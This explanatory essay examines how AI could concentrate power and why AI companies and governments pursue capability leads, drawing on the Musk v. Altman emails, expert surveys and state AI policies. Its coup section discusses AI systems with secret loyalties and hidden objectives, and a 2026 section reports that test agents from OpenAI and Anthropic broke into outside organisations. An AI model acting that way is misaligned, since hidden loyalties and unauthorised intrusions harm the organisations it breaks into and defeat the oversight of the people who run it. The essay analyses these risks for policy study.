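# Why AI Developers and States Seek Concentrated Capability, and What History Says About Rule by Superior Knowledge

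## What does it mean to concentrate power through AI?

Power is concentrated through AI when control over strong AI systems has enabled a few people to make a society's important decisions and others can no longer check them. Power here means the ability to make decisions that bind or strongly affect others, whether or not they agree. The sociologist Max Weber similarly wrote of carrying out one's will despite resistance, and Stead and Hobbs build on Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* to define the extreme cases. On their definition, AI must have enabled the actor to gain the power, the actor must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must have become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A monopolist who merely overcharges does not meet this definition, because the customers keep their political standing, and neither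 does a dictator whom a rival can still topple.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best current level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, can run the model. A thief or a spy can copy the weights, which are a file, but would still need compute, which takes years and billions of dollars to build. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems. Much of the worry about power comes from this possibility, because each improvement could speed up the next and turn a small advantage into a very large one.

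### Market share, capability and political power

Discussions of AI and power often conflate a large market share, a capability lead and political power. Market share is a company's portion of sales, while a capability lead is the time a rival would need to match the leader's present systems. A company can have either without the other. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so companies are turning to personal agents, programs that shop, write emails and make bookings for their users. An agent that knows someone's habits and has access to their bank account and calendar is hard to give up, and von Thun's *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026) points out that the largest firms can bundle theirs with a search engine or an office suite. A company could therefore dominate the market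 for agents with a model no better than its rivals'. A developer may also hold a lead that earns it nothing yet. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public.

Political power is different from dominance in a market or in AI capability. A dominant firm can raise prices and deprive competitors of resources, but it cannot conscript, tax or imprison anyone. The main dispute is whether either kind of dominance would turn into political power, and evidence of dominance is not evidence of political power.

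### Who holds frontier AI now

In mid-2026 no AI company was far ahead. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another and called Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots fairly interchangeable.

Fewer companies control the hardware. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, in the Croatian trade magazine Bug, puts Nvidia's share at a little over 60%, but it measures total computing capacity rather than one quarter's sales, with Google and Amazon contributing most of the rest. In January 2026 the research organisation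 Epoch AI estimated total capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the electricity they need at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022.

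The firms with the best AI models do not always own the computers that run them. *The small club of AI giants* (Hindustan Times, 2026), summarising a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do not control chips, data centres or cloud platforms and secure compute through long-term partnerships. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Such developers depend on their suppliers, and one of the big cloud companies, Google, is also a direct rival.

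None of this has to last. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on whether models become a commodity and whether entry stays expensive. If entry becomes cheap, many firms reach the frontier or find their own niches. If it stays expensive, only giant firms compete, even if their models are interchangeable.

### Why rulers have needed many people

If owning good models and many chips is not yet political power, the traditional explanation is that the owner still needs people. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, the launch essay of a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, observes that states have always projected force through soldiers and police, governed through a large bureaucracy, and paid for both with taxes on what ordinary people earn or produce. He cites David Hume, who held that rulers have only opinion to support them.

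This dependence limits rulers. Their orders pass through people who can refuse, delay, leak or desert, so a ruler must pay, persuade or frighten them into compliance. The people closest to the top are generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could mount a challenge (in a company, the board and senior executives). Stead and Hobbs call this group the ruling coalition. The wider population can also refuse to work, buy or serve in the army. Healthy, contented citizens work better, pay more tax and rebel less, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them. Big undertakings also need big workforces. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to run.

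Rulers depend on many people more to hold and use power than to seize it. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The usual explanation for how so few can take a state, which Hadshar also gives, is that a coup is a coordination game in which the plotters win if the other units stay in barracks, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion or a belief that everyone else has already given in. Even a small coup therefore needs a great many people to acquiesce, and the next morning the new ruler still needs clerks, tax collectors and an army.

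AI labour could remove the check that comes from rulers needing people's cooperation. Automated armies would not desert, strikes would not stop factories without workers, and a state that drew its revenue from data centres could ignore its unemployed. This would require machines that do physical as well as mental work, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) concerns systems far more capable than those that existed when it was written. The timing is also very uncertain. In a survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance of all occupations being automated until 2116. The gap matters for politics because a check disappears when a machine actually replaces the soldier or the official, not when one could. The checks also need not all disappear at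 once, so a state with an automated tax base and a human army would still have to keep its soldiers loyal.

### Three routes, and how they meet

Hadshar's profile describes three ways in which control over AI labour might become control over the important decisions.

One way to concentrate power through AI is to seize institutions outright. A small group could use AI workforces in place of the human supporters that takeovers have always required. It could gain command of automated military forces or, more speculatively, have such a large advantage in skilled AI labour that it could outmanoeuvre a whole country. Taking over one government could be a long step towards extreme concentration of power, but it would not amount to it, because no single government makes all the decisions that matter today.

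Another is economic dominance. Around half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a developer with even a temporary monopoly on systems that do the same work could collect a good part of it. From there, compounding growth might let a company or country outgrow everyone else. For illustration, an economy that starts equal to the rest of the world combined and grows at 30% a year, while the rest grows at 5%, would hold 99% of the total in about 22 years. But the conditions for this are hard to meet. The leader would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, stop its technology from leaking for all that time, and not worry that a faction inside it might come to dominate it in the same way. Hadshar herself regards these economic scenarios as quite speculative.

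A less dramatic economic mechanism looks stronger. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, governments would lose their self-interested reason to serve voters, and elections might continue without deciding much. This would not require a plot or a monopoly, since the effect would be the same with five evenly matched companies as with one.

The third route is interference with public understanding. Some of it would be deliberate, such as secrecy about what the systems can do or persuasion campaigns tailored to individual legislators. Some would be unintended, because events may move too fast for people without the best AI to follow, and advice from AI systems may favour the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration of power on its own.

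Hadshar worries most about seizures of power, concentrated wealth and public confusion in combination. Whoever seizes a government or a leading company gains control over money and information. Wealth buys political influence, which puts its holders in a better position to attempt a seizure, and a public that can't tell what is happening is poorly placed to resist either the seizure or the concentration of wealth. But those who hold power now, including electorates and the press, have strong reasons to defend it, and the regulatory response may be good enough. The feedback from automated AI research may also be weak, and would-be rulers may hesitate to depend entirely on AI systems that might turn on them.

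### The risk of AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues discuss the seizure route at length and name three risk factors. Singular loyalty means that AI systems which replace soldiers or officials answer to one leader rather than to the law, so they would not refuse that leader's unlawful orders. Secret loyalty means that systems appear to serve the public or their institution while covertly serving whoever arranged it. Exclusive access means that a handful of executives or officials can use capabilities nobody else has, for instance in strategy or weapons design. Exclusive access makes the other two worse, since outsiders with weaker AI may be unable to detect a hidden loyalty.

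Part of the argument is about how much labor one company could command. One estimate is that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Dividing that by estimates of what a human brain performs, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, gives between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. That range spans four orders of magnitude, and the calculation assumes, without showing, that AI will match the brain in efficiency.

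They do not assume that there is only one leading project, though a single project would make the danger significantly greater, and they think established democracies are exposed as well as autocracies. They do not say how many people would try to seize power, which matters for estimating a probability but less for deciding whether to take precautions. The precautions they propose are mostly moderate: rules against AI assistance with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers for military systems, and wider access to the best models. They accept that a powerful leader might remove many of these. As for secret loyalties, researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these demonstrations as very basic and easy to detect.

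### What experts expect

Few expert surveys have systematically compared the different risks from AI with one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did so using a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasoning. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody takes additional measures and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

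Power centralisation ranked fourth of 24 risks, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, though its exact rank means little because the top five all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. Experts gave it an 18.0% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual (95% interval 12.1 to 24.8) and 11% with mitigations, one of five risks to stay above 10%. It was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5% of participants, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. One expert called it perhaps the most stubborn risk, because AI's developers are also best placed to capture its benefits.

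The 18% estimate covers much more than the chance of an AI-enabled tyranny by 2030. Participants rated "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", a category that includes a good deal of ordinary inequality, and "catastrophic" covered anything from authoritarian lock-in to a financial loss above $100 billion. Only 80 of the 272 participants claimed expertise in this risk. Panellists could nominate themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and specialists tend to put higher odds on extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this and describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay about forecasts of human extinction, goes further and argues that such numbers rest on no validated model and make guesswork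 look precise. The objection applies nearly as strongly here, since there is no record of past cases to count. The study does show that many informed people rank the concentration of power alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and that they expect moderate safeguards to reduce the danger without removing it.

Individual estimates are even less reliable, though the reasoning behind them can be useful. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Nonplus admits that the figure comes largely from gut feeling. Most of the risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who joins forces with a leading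 company. Scenarios involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

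## Why do AI companies want to be ahead of everyone else?

The people who run and fund AI companies have four main motives for wanting a lead. A bigger developer can spread the cost of a model over more customers and make more money. A lead in AI might also grow by itself, in which case a company that fell behind could never catch up. Founders may fear what a rival would do with the technology, and some of them want power, or trust their own judgement more than anyone else's. These motives are hard to tell apart because one decision, such as raising a billion dollars for chips, can serve all of them.

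The difference matters to anyone who wants to change what companies do. A tax or a competition ruling can make a lead less profitable, but it would do little to slow someone who believes a dangerous rival is about to win.

### Profit from scale

A developer pays for the compute and researchers that produce a model before it sells anything, and this cost is the same however many customers it gets. A $10 billion development cost adds $1 to the cost of each unit of use if the company sells 10 billion units, and $10 if it sells 1 billion. The average cost of a unit is F/q + c, where F is the development cost, q is the number of units sold and c is the cost of running the model for one more unit.

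Suppose a large company and a small one each spend $10 billion developing equally good models, and each unit they sell costs another $2 to supply. If the large company sells 10 billion units and the small one sells 1 billion, their average costs per unit are $3 and $12. At a price of $5, the large company earns $20 billion and the small one loses $7 billion. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models therefore tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could.

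The tendency is weaker when c is higher. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but an AI model needs compute for every answer. If running the model cost $50 a unit, the two average costs would be $51 and $60, and a small company with cheaper electricity or a better product might survive. The leader also has to pay F again for each generation because models go out of date, and a rival with enough money can try again each time.

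An AI company's average cost per user falls as it gains users, so a company with a slightly worse model and a billion captive users would have lower average costs than a rival with a better model and fewer users. Developers seeking profit therefore have a reason to pursue a lead in capability only if better models attract customers, or if the revenue from one model pays for a better successor.

*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, points out that the AI industry is highly innovative despite having few companies. It draws on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their work on innovation and growth. Firms invest in invention partly because they hope to have a market to themselves for a while, so a government that removed this prospect could cause higher prices and worse products in the long run. This policy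 argument assumes that companies want market power.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make a more extreme forecast in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Anyone can copy information for almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and a journalist or scientist who produces it earns little. Secrecy, copyright and the difficulty of digesting large amounts of material used to slow the copying. AI removes much of that difficulty. Only firms big enough to gather information from everywhere and keep what they make of it to themselves can still profit. Any two such firms would be worth more combined than apart, so they would keep combining, and Vincent, Prewitt and Li see no natural limit to this. They call the end point a "capital singularity", in which money, information and market power are in very few hands or even one.

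The claim that every combination makes the parties stronger is the weak step in this argument. Large firms are hard to manage, and competition authorities block mergers. Easy copying also hurts AI companies, since developers train models on the output of their leading competitors, as Vincent and colleagues note. But the argument does explain why an executive might think a medium-sized AI company has no future, which is a strong reason to try to be the biggest.

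Investors may think so too. In *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), a Bloomberg column republished by ThePrint, Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management argues that AI companies' valuations make sense only if one of them ends up with a monopoly. MacroScan's *Mega AI Bubble* reports valuations of about $965 billion for Anthropic after its latest funding round and $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026.

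Mukunda gives no calculation, but a rough one is possible. Suppose one of these two companies will take the whole market and the other will be worth nothing. Investors who accept both valuations must then expect the winner to be worth at least the sum, about $1.8 trillion. Nvidia and Google's parent company Alphabet are already worth more than that. So the valuations are consistent with a bet on a monopoly, but also with a very large market in which several companies do well, and the word "only" is too strong. Valuations also reflect investors' hopes, which a founder who takes their money may not share. Still, a company that has sold shares at such a price is under pressure to justify it, and both companies filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026.

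### A lead that grows by itself

In a fundraising document reported by TechCrunch in April 2023, Anthropic claimed that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later rounds of training. If AI research were automated, a company six months ahead would get a better AI research assistant six months sooner, which would widen its lead. On this view, being second is worth very little, so a developer should spend whatever it takes to be ahead at the right moment.

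The claim is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed, because it was part of a sales pitch and gave investors a reason to invest immediately. It had not come true by mid-2026, when no company was far ahead. But the idea was older than the pitch, and people in the industry had written to each other about it when they were not selling anything to the public.

Many of these letters became public through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. The three men founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with the scientist Ilya Sutskever and others. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of their emails in its defence, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines these with those that came out in court.

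In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded a warning that publishing all AI research could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that if there were a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump in AI ability, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to success, although sharing was still useful for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", so OpenAI planned early on to keep its most valuable knowledge to itself, despite the openness its name suggested.

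By the summer of 2017, Sutskever thought that competing in AI required far more hardware. In a June update he estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. University laboratories had been able to compete with Google because Google's extra machines only let it run more experiments, not bigger ones. Researchers had now learned to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he estimated that Google's Brain team had around 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and then "an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the designs of the chip company Cerebras.

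Sutskever also argued that, with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of setting the initial conditions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. He thought this could take less than $10 billion of hardware and might be only six to eight years away. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. That forecast was wrong, but it suggests that OpenAI's leaders really did expect a decisive moment soon, and people who expect one will pay a lot to be ahead.

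### Fear of a worse rival

OpenAI began with the motive of getting ahead of Google. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

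In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company that Demis Hassabis runs, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Ten years later he told the court much the same, testifying that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with no counterbalance (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he traced OpenAI's whole story to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours their own species.

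OpenAI's original remedy was to spread AI widely. Musk wrote in a draft of its founding announcement that the power of digital intelligence should not be too concentrated, and in March 2016 Brockman argued that many agents of about equal ability could keep a bad one in check. But OpenAI had to be about as strong as Google to counter it, so fear of Google gave OpenAI's leaders a reason to build a corporate giant of their own. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google, and in December that it had no chance of remaining relevant without billions of dollars a year. Donors would not give that much. Brockman had found some appetite for donations but a "very large appetite" for investments, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' profits.

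Musk and Brockman also discussed China. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman agreed and outlined how OpenAI could change from a nonprofit into a hardware company and then, at an unspecified date, into a government project.

Suppose a founder thinks that a rival's victory would do harm H, and that their own would do a smaller harm h. Entering the race shifts a probability p of winning from the rival to the founder, but it also adds harm R, because one more competitor makes everybody hurry. Entering is justified if p(H − h) is greater than R. The result depends almost entirely on H − h, the amount by which the rival is worse, which each founder estimates for themselves, and people tend to judge themselves favorably. If several founders each conclude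 that they are the most responsible, they all enter and each adds R, though at most one of them can be right.

A group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI and claimed that their own laboratories could be trusted with it. They argue that market incentives then turned both companies into giants that guard future investor value rather than the public interest. This fits the companies' fundraising history, but the evidence doesn't show that the change was as complete as they suggest, because founders who still feared a rival would also need investors.

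### The 2017 quarrel over control

If OpenAI's founders feared that one person might control AGI, they had to decide who would control OpenAI. In the summer of 2017 they agreed that it needed a for-profit arm, then argued for about six weeks over the terms.

Musk wanted to be chief executive, and a go-between, Shivon Zilis, reported that he was "fairly non-negotiable" on owning between 50% and 60%. In an email of 13 September he proposed to appoint four directors while the other three founders held three seats in total, which would "unequivocally" give him initial control. He said this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. At 16, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

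Brockman and Sutskever didn't believe that Musk would give up control. In an email on 20 September with the subject "Honest Thoughts", they told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Both men shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

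Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Their best argument in reply was that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so their leaving would no longer hurt it. A founder's promise to share power later is therefore unreliable, because once the company is that powerful, nobody can make him keep it. Musk answered within ten minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying or to keeping it a nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018.

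Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) adds Altman's sworn account. Altman said that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Musk was suing Altman when he gave this testimony, and Altman was recalling a conversation from nearly nine years earlier. However, Musk's own email also states that he wanted initial control.

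Wanting control is different from wanting power for its own sake. Musk may have thought he was the safest person to be in charge, and he was the largest donor, having given roughly $38 million by his own count. Altman's first plan showed a milder form of the same confidence. In June 2015 he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied "Agree on all". Neither man explained in these emails why the rest of the world should accept those five.

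In "Honest Thoughts," Brockman and Sutskever also raised doubts about Altman, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of financial return within two or three years had driven their own decisions, and so they had not objected to Musk's terms sooner.

### What the trial could prove about motive

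In May 2026, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI after the three-year time limit (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. The court never decided who was telling the truth about OpenAI's purpose, so the verdict does not prove that OpenAI kept faith with its mission or that Musk invented his complaint. Musk said he would appeal.

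The documents are better evidence than the verdict, but they are also biased because both sides chose what to put forward. OpenAI's own collection has many redactions, and its title accuses Musk of having wanted a for-profit company himself. When Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's private journal, OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that they had cherry-picked it.

Brockman's journal comes closest to showing what someone thought in private. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. He told the court that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he said the mission was always his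 first goal. The journal entry shows that he thought about becoming very rich, but it doesn't rule out that he also cared about the mission.

Another exhibit, which contains the line "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad", is weaker evidence, though it looks more damaging. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* attributes the line to Altman without giving a basis, and tentatively dates it to around 2018. Until someone establishes who wrote it and to whom, it is not evidence about Altman.

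Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, as concluding from the trial, "It's power." The record supports a narrower conclusion. Emails about board seats and shares prove what people asked for, and Musk asked for control. They are weaker evidence of why he wanted it, because people in a negotiation give the reasons most likely to persuade the others. Altman's 2015 emails about the good of the world went to a billionaire whose money he needed. "Honest Thoughts" deserves more weight because its senders knew they might lose their biggest funder. But this evidence comes from a few people at one organisation, mostly between 2015 and 2018, so it is little evidence of what motivates the managers of Google or Meta, or OpenAI's present investors.

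Public statements need the same caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei named AI companies themselves among the actors who might misuse powerful AI to gain control. He wrote that they run large data centres, train the best models, know most about using them and, in some cases, reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, but mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Chief executives rarely describe their own industry this way, and the admission could bring Anthropic stricter regulation. It could also earn the company a reputation for candour, which helps to sell a product that customers have to trust. The statement shows that Amodei understands the danger, but it doesn't show what he would give up to avoid it.

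Mukunda prefers to look at what the companies do, and sees a struggle for power in their political spending. In the 2026 Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, AI companies and their executives backed different candidates, and AI billionaires spent more than $29 million in total. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Spending on this scale shows that AI donors want influence over lawmakers, but banks and drug companies want that too, and a desire for lighter regulation would be enough to explain it.

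### Slowing down in 2026

Two companies gave up some of their lead in the summer of 2026, which offers a better test of their motives. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of its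 next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

If these companies believed that every week counted towards an unbeatable lead, the pauses would be hard to explain. Either they don't believe it as firmly as the 2023 pitch implied, or they thought carrying on was more dangerous than losing time. But the August pauses were a modest sacrifice. They lasted weeks, when the leading companies were months apart at most, and they followed embarrassing accidents that could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after resuming its largest run. A company that cared only about profit might have paused too. The September pause is harder to explain by profit alone, because OpenAI set no date for ending it and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

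Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever anyone else did. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

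The evaluators are the part of the plan that slows development the least. Anthropic made slowing down depend on an agreement with others, as a company would if it feared that a worse rival would use the time to overtake it. Anthropic had already moved in this direction in February, when it rewrote its safety policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

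Fear of rivals explains this pattern well, but a company protecting its market share would also refuse to stop alone. Even an agreement to slow down would not fully show which motive was at work, because it would reassure companies that fear their rivals and also save every company that signed it billions of dollars in training costs.

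## Why do governments want the strongest AI under their control?

Governments want strong AI for military advantage, economic growth, and control over the companies and citizens inside their borders. Military advantage is relative, so one state gains it only if another falls behind. Growth comes mostly from firms and households using AI, and a country can achieve that with models slightly behind the best. Control at home depends on whether a ministry or a developer decides what a model will do, regardless of how good foreign models are. These aims can conflict. Selling AI chips abroad earns money but strengthens a rival, and a government that tells its developers what to do may slow them down.

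### The security dilemma

No world government protects states from one another, so each arms itself. When one state does, its neighbours can see the weapons but not the intentions behind them, so they arm too, and the first state may end up less safe than before. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. It can arise even between states that only want to be left alone. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

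AI makes it very hard to distinguish defensive or civilian capabilities from offensive ones. A model that helps engineers find and repair weaknesses in their own country's software will find the same weaknesses in a neighbour's. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are being used to answer shopping questions or to design missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. It argues that states compete over AI because they are insecure, not because they want to dominate. It predicts that chips will become a basis of economic power, because a country with enough of them could run AI agents as a workforce. It also warns about weapons that AI might help to invent. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure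 would be terrible but would leave nuclear deterrence intact. Sensors that could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher would be worse, because a nuclear power relies on hidden weapons to strike back after an attack. The paper calls the result a "strategic monopoly", with every rival at the mercy of one state.

These weapons are speculative, but a defence ministry that waits for proof that they work may get it too late, so the possibility is enough to start an arms race. The claim that states don't seek dominance needs more support. If one state does seek it, its rivals' fear is justified, and reassurance will not remove that fear.

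### Official aims in the United States and China

American officials have openly described dominance as the goal. In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Donald Trump wrote that national security required "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that his AI adviser, David Sacks, said the country had to win the AI race "to remain the leading economic and military power". The White House (2025) also promised that the plan's more than 90 federal policy actions would raise living standards and help export American AI.

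In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up research. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) again describes a "race for global technology dominance". Hendrix (2025) reports in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* that the administration called the effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) states a much less warlike aim, to double the productivity of American science. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, whereas the legal research group LawAI points out that the Genesis Mission order can't by itself provide new money or legal authority.

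China's main published AI policy is about adoption. In *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the State Council told ministries and provinces to bring AI into nearly every industry by 2035 and encouraged open-source development. *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, gives targets of over 70% adoption of "smart terminals" by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and describes AI as "an international public good for all". In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee included the programme, known as AI Plus, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

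AI Plus also serves state control at home. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) lists "governance capacity", the state's ability to run the country, as one of six areas. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* (2025) notes a large role for state capital and a promise of AI legislation.

So the two governments describe success differently. China can reach 90% adoption without any other country losing, whereas American dominance requires everyone else to be behind. But China also appears to want to lead. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 plan, in which Beijing aimed to become a global AI leader by 2030. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's army has tried to use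 AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Free Chinese models could also make other countries dependent on China, even if China presents them as public goods.

Two countries can be in a security dilemma even if they want different things. Chinese officials who read that America intends to be "unchallenged" have to plan for the possibility that it will succeed, while American officials who see AI spreading through Chinese industry have to consider what China's army will do with it.

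### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Suppose the United States gathered its best researchers and chips into one project to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. China would be in danger, along with everyone else, if the project lost control of the system, and would be at America's mercy if it didn't. Either way, Hendrycks and colleagues argue, China would have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one. They argue that this threat should deter both countries from starting, and call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers.

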